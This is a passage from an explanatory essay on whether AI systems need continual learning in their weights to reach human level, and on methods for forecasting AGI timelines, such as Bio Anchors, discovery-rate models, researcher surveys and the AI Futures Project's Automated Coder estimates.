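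That result concerns plasticity and doesn't show that the networks remembered old tasks. Resetting units might even make forgetting worse, since a unit that a model uses only for annual tax returns may look useless for the rest of the year. So the experiment gives limited support to Sutton's recent claim that forgetting is "totally curable" with the ideas behind the method.

People learn for decades without catastrophic forgetting, so it must be avoidable. One explanation is that the hippocampus stores new memories quickly, in patterns that overlap little, while the neocortex changes slowly. Engineers can already reduce forgetting on small problems. It's unclear whether more of this work would be enough to prevent it in a large model that learns from unsorted experience, or whether that requires a new idea.

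### Whether skill has to reach the weights

In June 2025 Patel called the lack of continual learning a "huge huge problem". He compared current AI systems to a saxophone class in which each student plays once, makes a mistake and goes home, leaving written advice for the next student. Nobody learns the saxophone from it, however good the advice becomes. Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, later agreed that the lack of continual learning was a major obstacle.

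The analogy is strongest for skills that are hard to put into words and weaker for office work, where a note can record much of what a new employee learns, such as who handles invoices and who handles complaints.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said in August 2025 that continual learning might be "not as difficult as it seems". His colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, thought that scaling up existing systems, without any special method, would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, expected the solution to need three to five more big papers. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that language models would transform the world even without continual learning. That may be true, but whether they would reach human level is a separate question.

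Patel returned to the subject in June 2026, in *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*. He concedes a model might become an Einstein within one long session, but says this would be wasted if none of what it learned got back into the weights. Developers spend 30 to 50% of their computing power on serving users, and he points out that the model learns almost nothing from this work, even though it shows which mistakes the model makes in real organisations. He also thinks people generalise well partly because they compress what they learn, whereas a context window keeps everything word for word.

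Sutton goes further. In Sequoia Capital's *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he says "all learning is continual" and finds it odd that the field needs a special term for it. He and his former student Khurram Javed have founded a company, Oak Lab, to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their main argument, which they call the big world hypothesis, is that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so whatever an agent knows is an approximation that it has to keep correcting.

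That is a good reason for an agent to keep adapting, but it doesn't show where the corrections must be stored. A model that reads today's prices before answering corrects its approximation without changing its weights. Sutton and Javed's argument also needs the premise that notes and context can't hold enough corrections or can't turn them into skill.

Fixed weights also have safety advantages. A developer can test a model before release and expect it to stay the same afterwards. If every user's feedback changed the model, malicious users could teach it to be racist. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests might no longer be valid for a model that keeps learning. Developers would therefore still have some reluctance to update weights even if the problem of forgetting were solved.

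### Six months in a context window

Patel notes that many employees take six months to become worth their salary, and optimists ask why a model couldn't hold those six months in its context window. Some rough figures, which are illustrative rather than measured, show what that would involve.

Six months of full-time work is about 1,000 hours. If a worker reads and writes 10,000 tokens an hour, the total is 10⁷ tokens. If the model must also watch the screen, at one frame a second and 250 tokens a frame, it takes in

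1,000 × 3,600 × 250 = 9 × 10⁸ tokens.

Each token also adds to the model's key-value cache. For each token, DeepSeek-V3, which was designed to keep this cache small, stores 576 two-byte numbers in each of its 61 layers, or about 70 kilobytes. The table adds a third case in which the worker keeps only 500 words of notes for each hour.

| What the model keeps | Tokens | Million-token windows | Cache |
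|---|---|---|---|
| 500 words of notes an hour | 6.7 × 10⁵ | 0.7 | 47 gigabytes |
| All the text | 10⁷ | 10 | 0.7 terabytes |
| The screen, once a second | 9 × 10⁸ | 900 | 63 terabytes |

Several companies offer context windows of one to two million tokens, so the full text is only five to ten times too long. Its cache would need about as much memory as DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights at one byte each, but each worker would need a separate cache. The less memory-efficient design of Meta's Llama 3.1 would make the caches about seven times larger.

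Storing 0.7 terabytes on a disk is cheap, but a standard transformer reads the whole cache for every token it produces. One Rubin chip reads 16,400 gigabytes a second, so it would need 43 milliseconds to read the text cache and almost four seconds to read the screen cache. Designs that read only a selected part of the cache would avoid much of this delay. Keeping the text therefore looks like an engineering problem, while keeping every screenshot looks wasteful for the foreseeable future.

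A model must also be able to use what it stores. *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* warns that a model's performance can depend strongly on where in a long input the relevant information appears. Patel quotes Amodei as saying that models may do worse on contexts longer than those they were trained on. Patel infers that training on short tasks may not prepare a model for long ones, though he admits he may be reading too much into the remark.

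Notes avoid the problem of size but lose detail. OpenAI acknowledges that its coding tool's summaries of long sessions could leave out why a fix had failed. Notes can also interfere with each other. In *When Continual Learning Moves to Memory*, Hu, Long and Wang (2026) argue that external memory still faces the trade-off between stability and plasticity, because old and new experiences compete to be retrieved.

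### How far fixed weights have gone

The best evidence for the optimists comes from METR, a research group that measures the length of tasks AI systems can complete. A model's 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) put this at 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. All of these models worked with fixed weights, so any limit they impose did not prevent a rise from minutes to a couple of working days.

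In May 2026, METR said that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks. A correction in March had already lowered recent models' values by up to 20%. METR also warns that a 12-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can do half of everything a person does in 12 hours, because the tasks are mostly software work with results that a program can check.

METR's time horizon is based on how long tasks take people who are skilled but new to the project. In its original 2025 paper, METR compared such newcomers with the code's maintainers on a few real tasks from its own software, and the newcomers took 5 to 18 times as long. If that ratio held generally, a task that takes a newcomer 12 hours would take a maintainer between 40 minutes and 2.4 hours. Much of the difference presumably comes from what people learn on the job, so a model's time horizon can grow a great deal without showing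 that the model could learn the same things.

### Does the tenth task go better than the first?

A test of learning on the job needs a series of related tasks in which early experience should help with later ones. Ordinary benchmarks can't measure this, even if a tester asks their questions in sequence, because their designers chose largely unrelated questions.

*Continual Learning Bench* (Asawa, Glaze and colleagues, 2026) includes six such series, among them sales forecasting, poker against a predictable opponent and repairs to one codebase. In another series, an agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database with cryptic table names, where some prices are in dollars and others in cents. The agent may run up to 15 exploratory queries per question and scores higher for using fewer. Halfway through, the database changes, so some of what the agent has learned becomes wrong.

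Each system goes through every series with its accumulated experience and again with a reset before each task. The difference in score is its gain. This stops a strong model from getting credit for learning when it was simply good from the start. To compare different series, the researchers divide the gain by the room for improvement:

normalised gain = (score with experience − score with resets) ÷ (maximum − score with resets)

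Suppose an agent with resets saves 20% of its queries and one with experience saves 60%. If the maximum is 100%, the normalised gain is 40 ÷ 80, or 50%.

The best system, Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history left in the context window and no special memory software, gained 25.4%. The same model gained 18.2% with a notepad it had to keep up to date. GPT-5.4 gained 20.1% from plain context but only 8.6% with ACE, a system that maintains a playbook of lessons and cost more than three times as much to run. Claude Opus 4.7, a generally stronger model, gained less than Sonnet. The margins of error are between about 3 and 9 points, so the order near the top could easily change, but elaborate memory systems clearly didn't reliably improve results.

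Some of the failures look basic. In Snorkel AI's talk *Continual Learning Bench* (2026), project leader Parth Asawa describes an agent that forecast sales too high, then too low, and then went back to its first number instead of trying one in between. Another agent ignored some patient data because it decided the data belonged to a different study, which did not exist. Asawa expects another year or two of easy gains from better use of context and notes. In the long run, he thinks models will have to update their weights, and developers may have to train them from scratch to be good learners.

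His results can't establish that, because none of the systems updated its weights. They also don't show how the models compare with people. In late November 2026, Snorkel AI's *Continual Learning Bench* leaderboard still listed the same 12 systems, with a top gain of about 24%, and a human baseline was still in preparation. Whether a gain of 25% is poor or respectable depends on what an experienced analyst would achieve.

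Shu, Jiménez Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *AGENTCL*, examined how the choice of tasks affects the answer. They compared series of tasks built so that later ones could reuse earlier solutions, evidence or procedures with series that offered no such guarantee. The reusable series separated good memory designs from bad ones much more clearly. On the other series, memory often helped little and sometimes made the results worse. A company whose tasks have little in common might therefore be better off with an agent that keeps no memory of earlier tasks.

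Tests of recall can miss all this. *RAG in a Trenchcoat* (2026) found that a minimal memory system that just looks up relevant passages did as well as complex systems on standard memory benchmarks. On harder tests of what memory is for, the minimal system was better at spotting patterns, while a more elaborate one was better at applying rules.

*From AutoResearch to Continual AutoResearch* (Qin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested five agents on series of machine-learning research problems, usually with 30 minutes for each problem. One copy of each agent kept its files and history from earlier problems, while the other started each problem afresh. A quarter of the way through the allotted time, the experienced copies led by an average of 24.0 points on a 100-point scale. At the deadline their average lead was 1.2 points, and only two of the five were still ahead.

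So experience made the agents faster but hardly improved their final work. Qin and colleagues interpret this as a sign that agents store lessons without using them well. They may be right, but some of the problems contain random noise, which limits how good any solution can be, and both copies may have been close to that limit. The researchers also ran most comparisons only once. Saving time is still very useful in a job, but people usually gain more than that from experience.

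### Weak memory or weak ability

*Continual Learning Exam* comes closest to real jobs. It has 120 tasks from 89 professional roles. Each task is a series of five assignments, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. Agents can keep notes and skills, but their weights stay fixed. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the 600 assignments and completed 23.3% of the tasks, even though it could revise a failed submission once after feedback.

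The low total is partly due to the rules, because an agent that fails one assignment forfeits all those above it. An agent with a constant 75% chance of passing each assignment it reached would finish 24% of the ladders and pass about 46% of all assignments. That is close to the actual result, so the totals alone show neither improvement nor decline. If later assignments are harder, agents could be learning even if their pass rate stays steady.

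A handbook could help show whether a model fails because it doesn't learn from experience or because it lacks ability. People who know the job would write down what the job teaches, such as the database's odd conventions, and the model would get this at the start. Suppose a model scores 30 out of 100 with resets, 45 with its own experience and 85 with the handbook. It can do the work once it knows how things are done, so its failure to learn them accounts for 40 points and all other weaknesses for at most 15. If it scored only 50 with the handbook, better memory would help little until the model became more capable.

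The handbook can mislead in either direction. Its writers may include the answers along with the conventions, which would exaggerate the importance of memory. They may also leave out skills they can't describe, as a saxophonist would. The handbook would then help too little, and the experimenter might blame the model's ability when the model had never acquired those skills.

### Notes against weight updates

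None of these tests settles the disagreement between Patel and Lambert, because none compares both ways of learning over months. A direct comparison would put copies of one model into the same simulated job for 1,000 hours. One copy would forget everything each night. Another would keep its history and notes. A third would do the same and also train each night on that day's work, with old material mixed in to limit forgetting. A group of new employees would do the job alongside them.

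*Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) counts a gain as learning only if it survives delay and interference, can be revised when the facts change, and carries over to tasks that differ from the remembered ones. The experimenter would therefore test all the learners on new problems every month, change some of the company's rules halfway through, and check at the end that the model still had the abilities it started with.

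Suppose the employees improve from 40% to 85% over the six months, and the copy that forgets stays at 50%. If the copy with notes reached 80% and nightly training added only two points, Lambert's side would be right for that job. If the copy with notes levelled off at 62% while nightly training reached 80%, Patel would be right that learning after training has to change the weights. But if the trained copy's general mathematics fell from 90% to 60% over the same period, the training would have improved one skill and weakened another.

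Both learning copies should get the same computing power, which the copy with notes could spend on rereading and reorganising them. Otherwise the effect of extra computation might be mistaken for a better way of learning. The job must also be long enough that its whole history doesn't fit in the context window, since plain context would probably look best in a shorter trial. Most series in *Continual Learning Bench* have between 12 and 40 tasks, and even the five streams in *ContinualSkillBench* (2026) have only 100 each.

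ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100% on ARC-AGI-3 in November 2026, but those games test learning only within a single session. Douglas's prediction was about learning that lasts, and the tests published by then don't show that it has come true. They don't rule it out either, because hardly anyone has tested a leading model that updates its weights while it works.

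## From a judgement about the bottleneck to a forecast

Someone who has decided what holds machines back still needs to estimate how fast that obstacle is shrinking before they can put a date on human-level AI, and the kind of forecast they need depends on the obstacle. Computing power grows along a measurable trend. New ideas turn up irregularly, and nobody knows how many are missing. Robots and their training data accumulate only as fast as companies build and deploy the robots.

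### Extending the trend in computing power

The best-known forecast based on computing power is a 2020 report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, usually called Bio Anchors. Cotra forecast when a developer could afford to train transformative AI, a model whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She warned in *Draft report on AI timelines* that she had not settled many of the forecast's inputs.

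She started by estimating how much computation the training would take with the methods of 2020. As Epoch AI explains, she treated the brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and made six guesses about what it took to "train" a brain. She then weighted each guess by how plausible she found it.

| Anchor | Assumption | Median FLOP | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | what a brain computes by age 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
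| Short horizon | brain-sized network, 1 second to 17 minutes per lesson | 10³² | 15% |
| Genome | as many parameters as the genome has bytes, years per lesson | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium horizon | brain-sized network, 17 minutes to 12 days per lesson | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long horizon | brain-sized network, 12 days to 32 years per lesson | 10³⁷ | 20% |
| Evolution | everything that nervous systems have computed since the first neurons | 10⁴¹ | 10% |

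The horizon is the amount of experience a model needs before anyone can tell whether a change made it better or worse. Feedback is immediate for a model that guesses the next word but might take a year for one that runs a company, so each lesson takes far more computation. Cotra considered the horizon her largest source of uncertainty. She assigned the remaining 10% of her probability to the possibility that all six guesses were much too low.

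She then estimated when a developer could pay for that much computation. She assumed that better methods would halve the requirement every two to three years, and that the price of computation would halve every two and a half years, with a total fall of about a millionfold. She also assumed that spending on a training run would double every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's annual output. These assumptions gave an 8% chance of transformative AI before 2030, 47% before 2050 and 78% before 2100.

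In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, February 2026), the blogger Scott Alexander attributes most of what he sees as the forecast's error to one input, the rate at which training methods improve. Cotra had in effect expected effective compute (computation multiplied by the efficiency of training methods) to grow 3.6-fold a year. John Crox, who checked a later version of the model against Epoch AI's data and projections, put the growth at 10.7-fold a year. Cotra was nearly right about spending and chip prices, but methods improved by about 200% a year instead of 30%. She had relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, where researchers had already made the easiest improvements, and had said that she spent the least time on this part.

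A simplified version of the model shows how much that matters. GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOP in 2020, so the medium-horizon anchor was 3 × 10¹¹ times as large. At 3.6-fold growth a year, closing the gap takes

log(3 × 10¹¹) ÷ log(3.6) ≈ 20.6 years,

which leads to 2041. (Cotra's own median was later, partly because she expected growth to slow.) At 10.7-fold growth the gap closes in 11 years, in 2031. By comparison, if the requirement were a thousand times larger, the faster growth would make up the difference in three years. If Dettmers were right that scaling is about to end, and only methods kept improving after 2027, at threefold a year, the date would slip to about 2035.

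Tom Davidson's later version of the model, which also allows AI to speed up its own development, gave 2030 with Crox's corrected figures. Alexander counts this in the method's favour because it fits what people now expect. But agreement with other forecasts is weak confirmation, and nobody has yet trained a transformative model to show how much computation it takes. *Contra Alexander's Half-Defence of Bio Anchors* objects that estimating this requirement was the hard part and that Cotra got it seriously wrong, but her error is also hard to establish before such a model exists. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, made the deeper objection that some new approach would probably make the whole calculation obsolete. Alexander says that none had appeared by early 2026.

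### Waiting for missing ideas

If an idea is missing, there may be no trend to extend. A simple alternative is to treat discovery like radioactive decay, with the same chance of success in every year that passes. If researchers make such discoveries at an average rate of r a year, then

chance of a discovery within t years = 1 − e^(−rt).

If researchers make one discovery every five years on average (a rate of 0.2 a year), the median wait for one idea is 3.5 years. If three ideas are missing and each depends on the one before, the median wait is about 13 years. It falls to about 8 if researchers can look for all three at once with the same chance of finding each. Within nine years, the chance of success is 83% for one idea and 27% for three in sequence. Bach's lowest guess was twelve missing regularities, which would take nearly 60 years to find one after another at this rate.

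The rate of 0.2 is an illustration, and nobody can measure the real one. But failing to make the discovery gives some evidence about it. Suppose we start out thinking the rate is equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.02. After ten years without a discovery, the chance that it is 0.2 falls from 50% to 14%, and the predicted wait should become much longer.

Patel doubts that continual learning, the idea he cares about most, will arrive all at once. In December 2025 he predicted that a company would soon release something it called continual learning, but that human-level continual learning might take another 5 to 10 years. He compares this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 made famous in 2020 and which developers are still improving. He expects AGI in a decade or two, partly because researchers keep overcoming what he had thought were the last obstacles and then finding more. If he is right that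 more obstacles will turn up, any count of missing ideas made today is probably too low.

### Building robots and collecting experience

When the obstacle is physical, the forecast depends on how fast companies build and deploy. Suppose, again as an illustration, that a robot can learn manual work only from a billion hours of recorded experience. A fleet of 10,000 robots, each working 4,000 hours a year, would record 40 million hours a year and take 25 years to reach a billion. If the fleet grew by 50% a year, it would reach a billion in the seventh year, and if it doubled every year, in the fifth.

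Under most definitions of human-level AI, one robot that could do every manual job would be enough, so the size of the fleet matters only because of the data. Fleet size matters in its own right for the milestone that Cotra (2026) proposes in *Self-sufficient AI* as a clearer target than AGI, a population of AI systems that could survive and grow indefinitely without people. That population would need its own mines, factories and robots. Cotra thinks this is plausible within 5 to 10 years. In Asterisk's *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy B. Lee tells her that it might never happen. They disagree about the shortcomings of today's robots and about workers' tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down.

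### Combining the diagnoses

Most people are unsure which diagnosis is right, and they can put that uncertainty into the forecast. The numbers here are invented to show the method. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.3 to computing power as the real obstacle, 0.5 to a missing idea, and 0.2 to robots and data. They think the chance of human-level AI by 2035 is 0.8 in the first case, 0.5 in the second and 0.05 in the third. The overall chance is

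0.3 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.50.

If they read Brooks and move 0.2 of the probability from the missing idea to robots and data, the result falls to 0.41, even though the pace of progress hasn't changed. If they instead change the definition to leave out physical work, and share the 0.2 originally given to robots and data between the other two diagnoses in proportion, the chance rises to 0.61.

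The calculation assumes that only one obstacle is real. If computing power and a missing idea both stood in the way, and the two were independent, the chance of overcoming both by 2035 would be 0.8 × 0.5, or 0.40. That is lower than the chance of overcoming either alone, so a forecaster who thinks there may be several obstacles should add a separate term for that case to the sum.

### What researchers name as the obstacle

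*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 in which 170 respondents chose one or more research approaches that might contribute most to a machine able to do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Cognitive science was the most common choice at 47.9%, ahead of artificial neural networks at 39.6%, faster hardware at 37.3%, large datasets at 35.5% and embodied systems at 34.9%. Methods that nobody knew yet were chosen by 32.5%.

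Respondents may not have taken the list very seriously, since 17.8% ticked "No method will ever contribute to this aim" but only 4.1% said there would never be a 50% chance of such a machine existing. The question was also about what would help, rather than what was holding the field back. Müller and Bostrom expected that people who thought bodies were crucial might give later dates, but they found no relevant correlation between the approaches people chose and the dates they predicted.

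In more recent surveys, researchers judged more directly whether present methods are enough. *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034* (Voss, 2026) reports the March 2025 results of a survey for the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), in which 76% of 475 researchers thought scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. In October 2026 the news site Cybernews put a similar question to 103 researchers. According to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* ("Researchers warn of AI's greatest risk"), 52.4% said AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough, 19.4% said current methods were enough, and 26.2% said they might be. The second sample is small and the wording differs, so the drop from 76% to 52.4% doesn't show that researchers changed their minds.

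Of the 103 Cybernews respondents, 22.3% thought AGI already existed, 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five years, a total of 66%. At least 18% must therefore have said both that AGI needs a breakthrough and that it is here or no more than five years away. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, seems to hold a similar view. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* reports that in April 2026 he listed continual learning, memory and reasoning as unsolved problems, and that in October he predicted AGI within two to three years. A missing idea therefore doesn't imply that AGI is far off. The timing depends on how quickly such ideas are discovered, which surveys rarely ask about.

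### Two forecasts and what they measure

The Forecasting Research Institute's experts gave an 80% chance that most of their panel would agree before 2100 that AGI existed. If that happened, they gave a 25% chance that it would be by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Multiplying by 0.8 gives rough unconditional chances of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The unconditional chance therefore reaches 50% in the late 2050s, several years after the 2050 date people usually quote.

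The institute's panel doesn't use a common model, so its forecast has no single bottleneck built in. But its definition of AGI affects which bottlenecks can matter. Under that definition, robotics can't delay AGI, but the price of computing can. Machines must also be able to do every desk job, so the date depends on the one that is hardest for machines. A job that takes months to learn, for example, would delay AGI even if machines had mastered all the others.

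The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for the scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts a much narrower milestone called the Automated Coder. This is an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. In the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for this milestone moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. An update in August changed the group's forecasts only slightly.

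In that update, the AI Futures Project no longer relies only on METR's time horizons. Its preferred method starts from uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. The simple version assumes that uplift minus one doubles at a steady pace. Kokotajlo puts present uplift at 2, the doubling time at 5 months and the uplift of an Automated Coder at 20. Uplift minus one therefore has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. The Automated Coder would then arrive in May 2028, counting from August 2026.

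Two other methods, based on time horizons and on AI companies' revenue, gave similar dates, which gives Kokotajlo some confidence. The three methods aren't fully independent, because the same forecasters chose the inputs for all of them and admit they may have been biased towards their existing views. In their main model, they treat effective compute as the driver of progress and assume that data keeps pace with methods. Eli, one of the forecasters, thinks that modelling data separately would probably make the dates later. For all the dates, the forecasters also assume that companies go as fast as is technically feasible, so a law or a voluntary pause could delay the milestone without refuting the forecast.

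The two groups can therefore both be right. AI could replace the programmers at one company in 2028 and still be unable to do some desk job in 2050. The groups probably still disagree, because the AI Futures Project expects automated coding to speed up everything that follows. Recent results favour the faster side. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most, and that AI experts had underestimated it too. The heads of AI companies had mostly been a little too optimistic. But 18 months of results are weak evidence of whether the last few jobs will take years or decades.

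Similarly worded questions still produce very different dates. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) ("It's not only the tech companies' rebels who are afraid") reports on AI Impacts' latest survey, conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026. The 1,580 respondents gave a median of 2042 for machines that do every task and 2098 for machines that could take over every occupation. The researchers don't know why the gap is so large. People at leading AI companies were probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less.

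### AI that does AI research

Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reports that some experts think superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027, because AI is speeding up research and might create a runaway loop. In the simple model of discovery, faster research raises the rate of discovery. Suppose three ideas are missing and the rate is 0.2 ideas a year. If AI triples the rate after two years, the median wait falls from about 13 years to about 6.

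AI companies report that the speed-up has begun. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, writes in *Import AI 455* that AI is now good enough to automate a major component of AI research and development. According to the AI Futures Project, Anthropic's surveys of its own staff indicated a coding speed-up of 1.25 times in September 2025 and 4 times in April 2026.

There are good reasons to doubt the growth between those figures. The first figure is a median among 30 especially heavy users of Anthropic's coding tool, while the second is a different kind of average. Employees may also overestimate how much their company's product helps them. METR measured a speed-up of only 1.04 to 1.2 times, though it thinks this is too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In Kokotajlo's simple model, starting from a speed-up of 4 instead of 2 brings the Automated Coder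 forward to September 2027, and starting from 1.2 delays it until spring 2029. If the doubling time were also ten months instead of five, the date would be early 2032.

Coding is also only part of research, so speeding it up speeds up research by a smaller factor. Suppose a project takes 100 days, half spent writing code and half waiting for experiments to run. Writing the code four times as fast would cut the project to 62.5 days, making it 1.6 times as fast. Even instant coding could only double the pace, unless AI also chose better experiments or got more information from each one.

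Patel's objection is more basic. He finds it very implausible that an automated researcher without a child's ability to learn could discover how to give machines that ability, when people have been trying for most of a century. He adds that companies wouldn't pay to teach their models PowerPoint if they expected such a researcher soon. His first point isn't decisive, because inventors don't need to have the ability they are trying to build, just as people who couldn't fly designed aircraft. His second is weaker still, because a company may want to sell a model that makes slides in the meantime.

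The evidence on whether AI can find new ideas is mixed. In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, a forecaster raises the estimated chance of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. But the rapid progress behind this increase is mostly on software tasks that are easy to check and need little original thought. The AI Futures Project mentions preliminary results where Claude Opus 5 matched human experts at research taste, the skill of judging which experiments are worth running. Those tasks also had checkable answers, whereas confirming a missing idea about learning might take years.

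Physical obstacles would take longer to overcome. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* (2026) describes the gap between what AI can compute and what laboratories can physically carry out as a significant constraint on biology, and describes data as a critical bottleneck. Automated researchers can't build a robot factory by writing code, but they might reduce how much experience each robot needs. In the billion-hour example, a method that needed a tenth as much data would let the fleet that doubles every year finish in under two years instead of nearly five.
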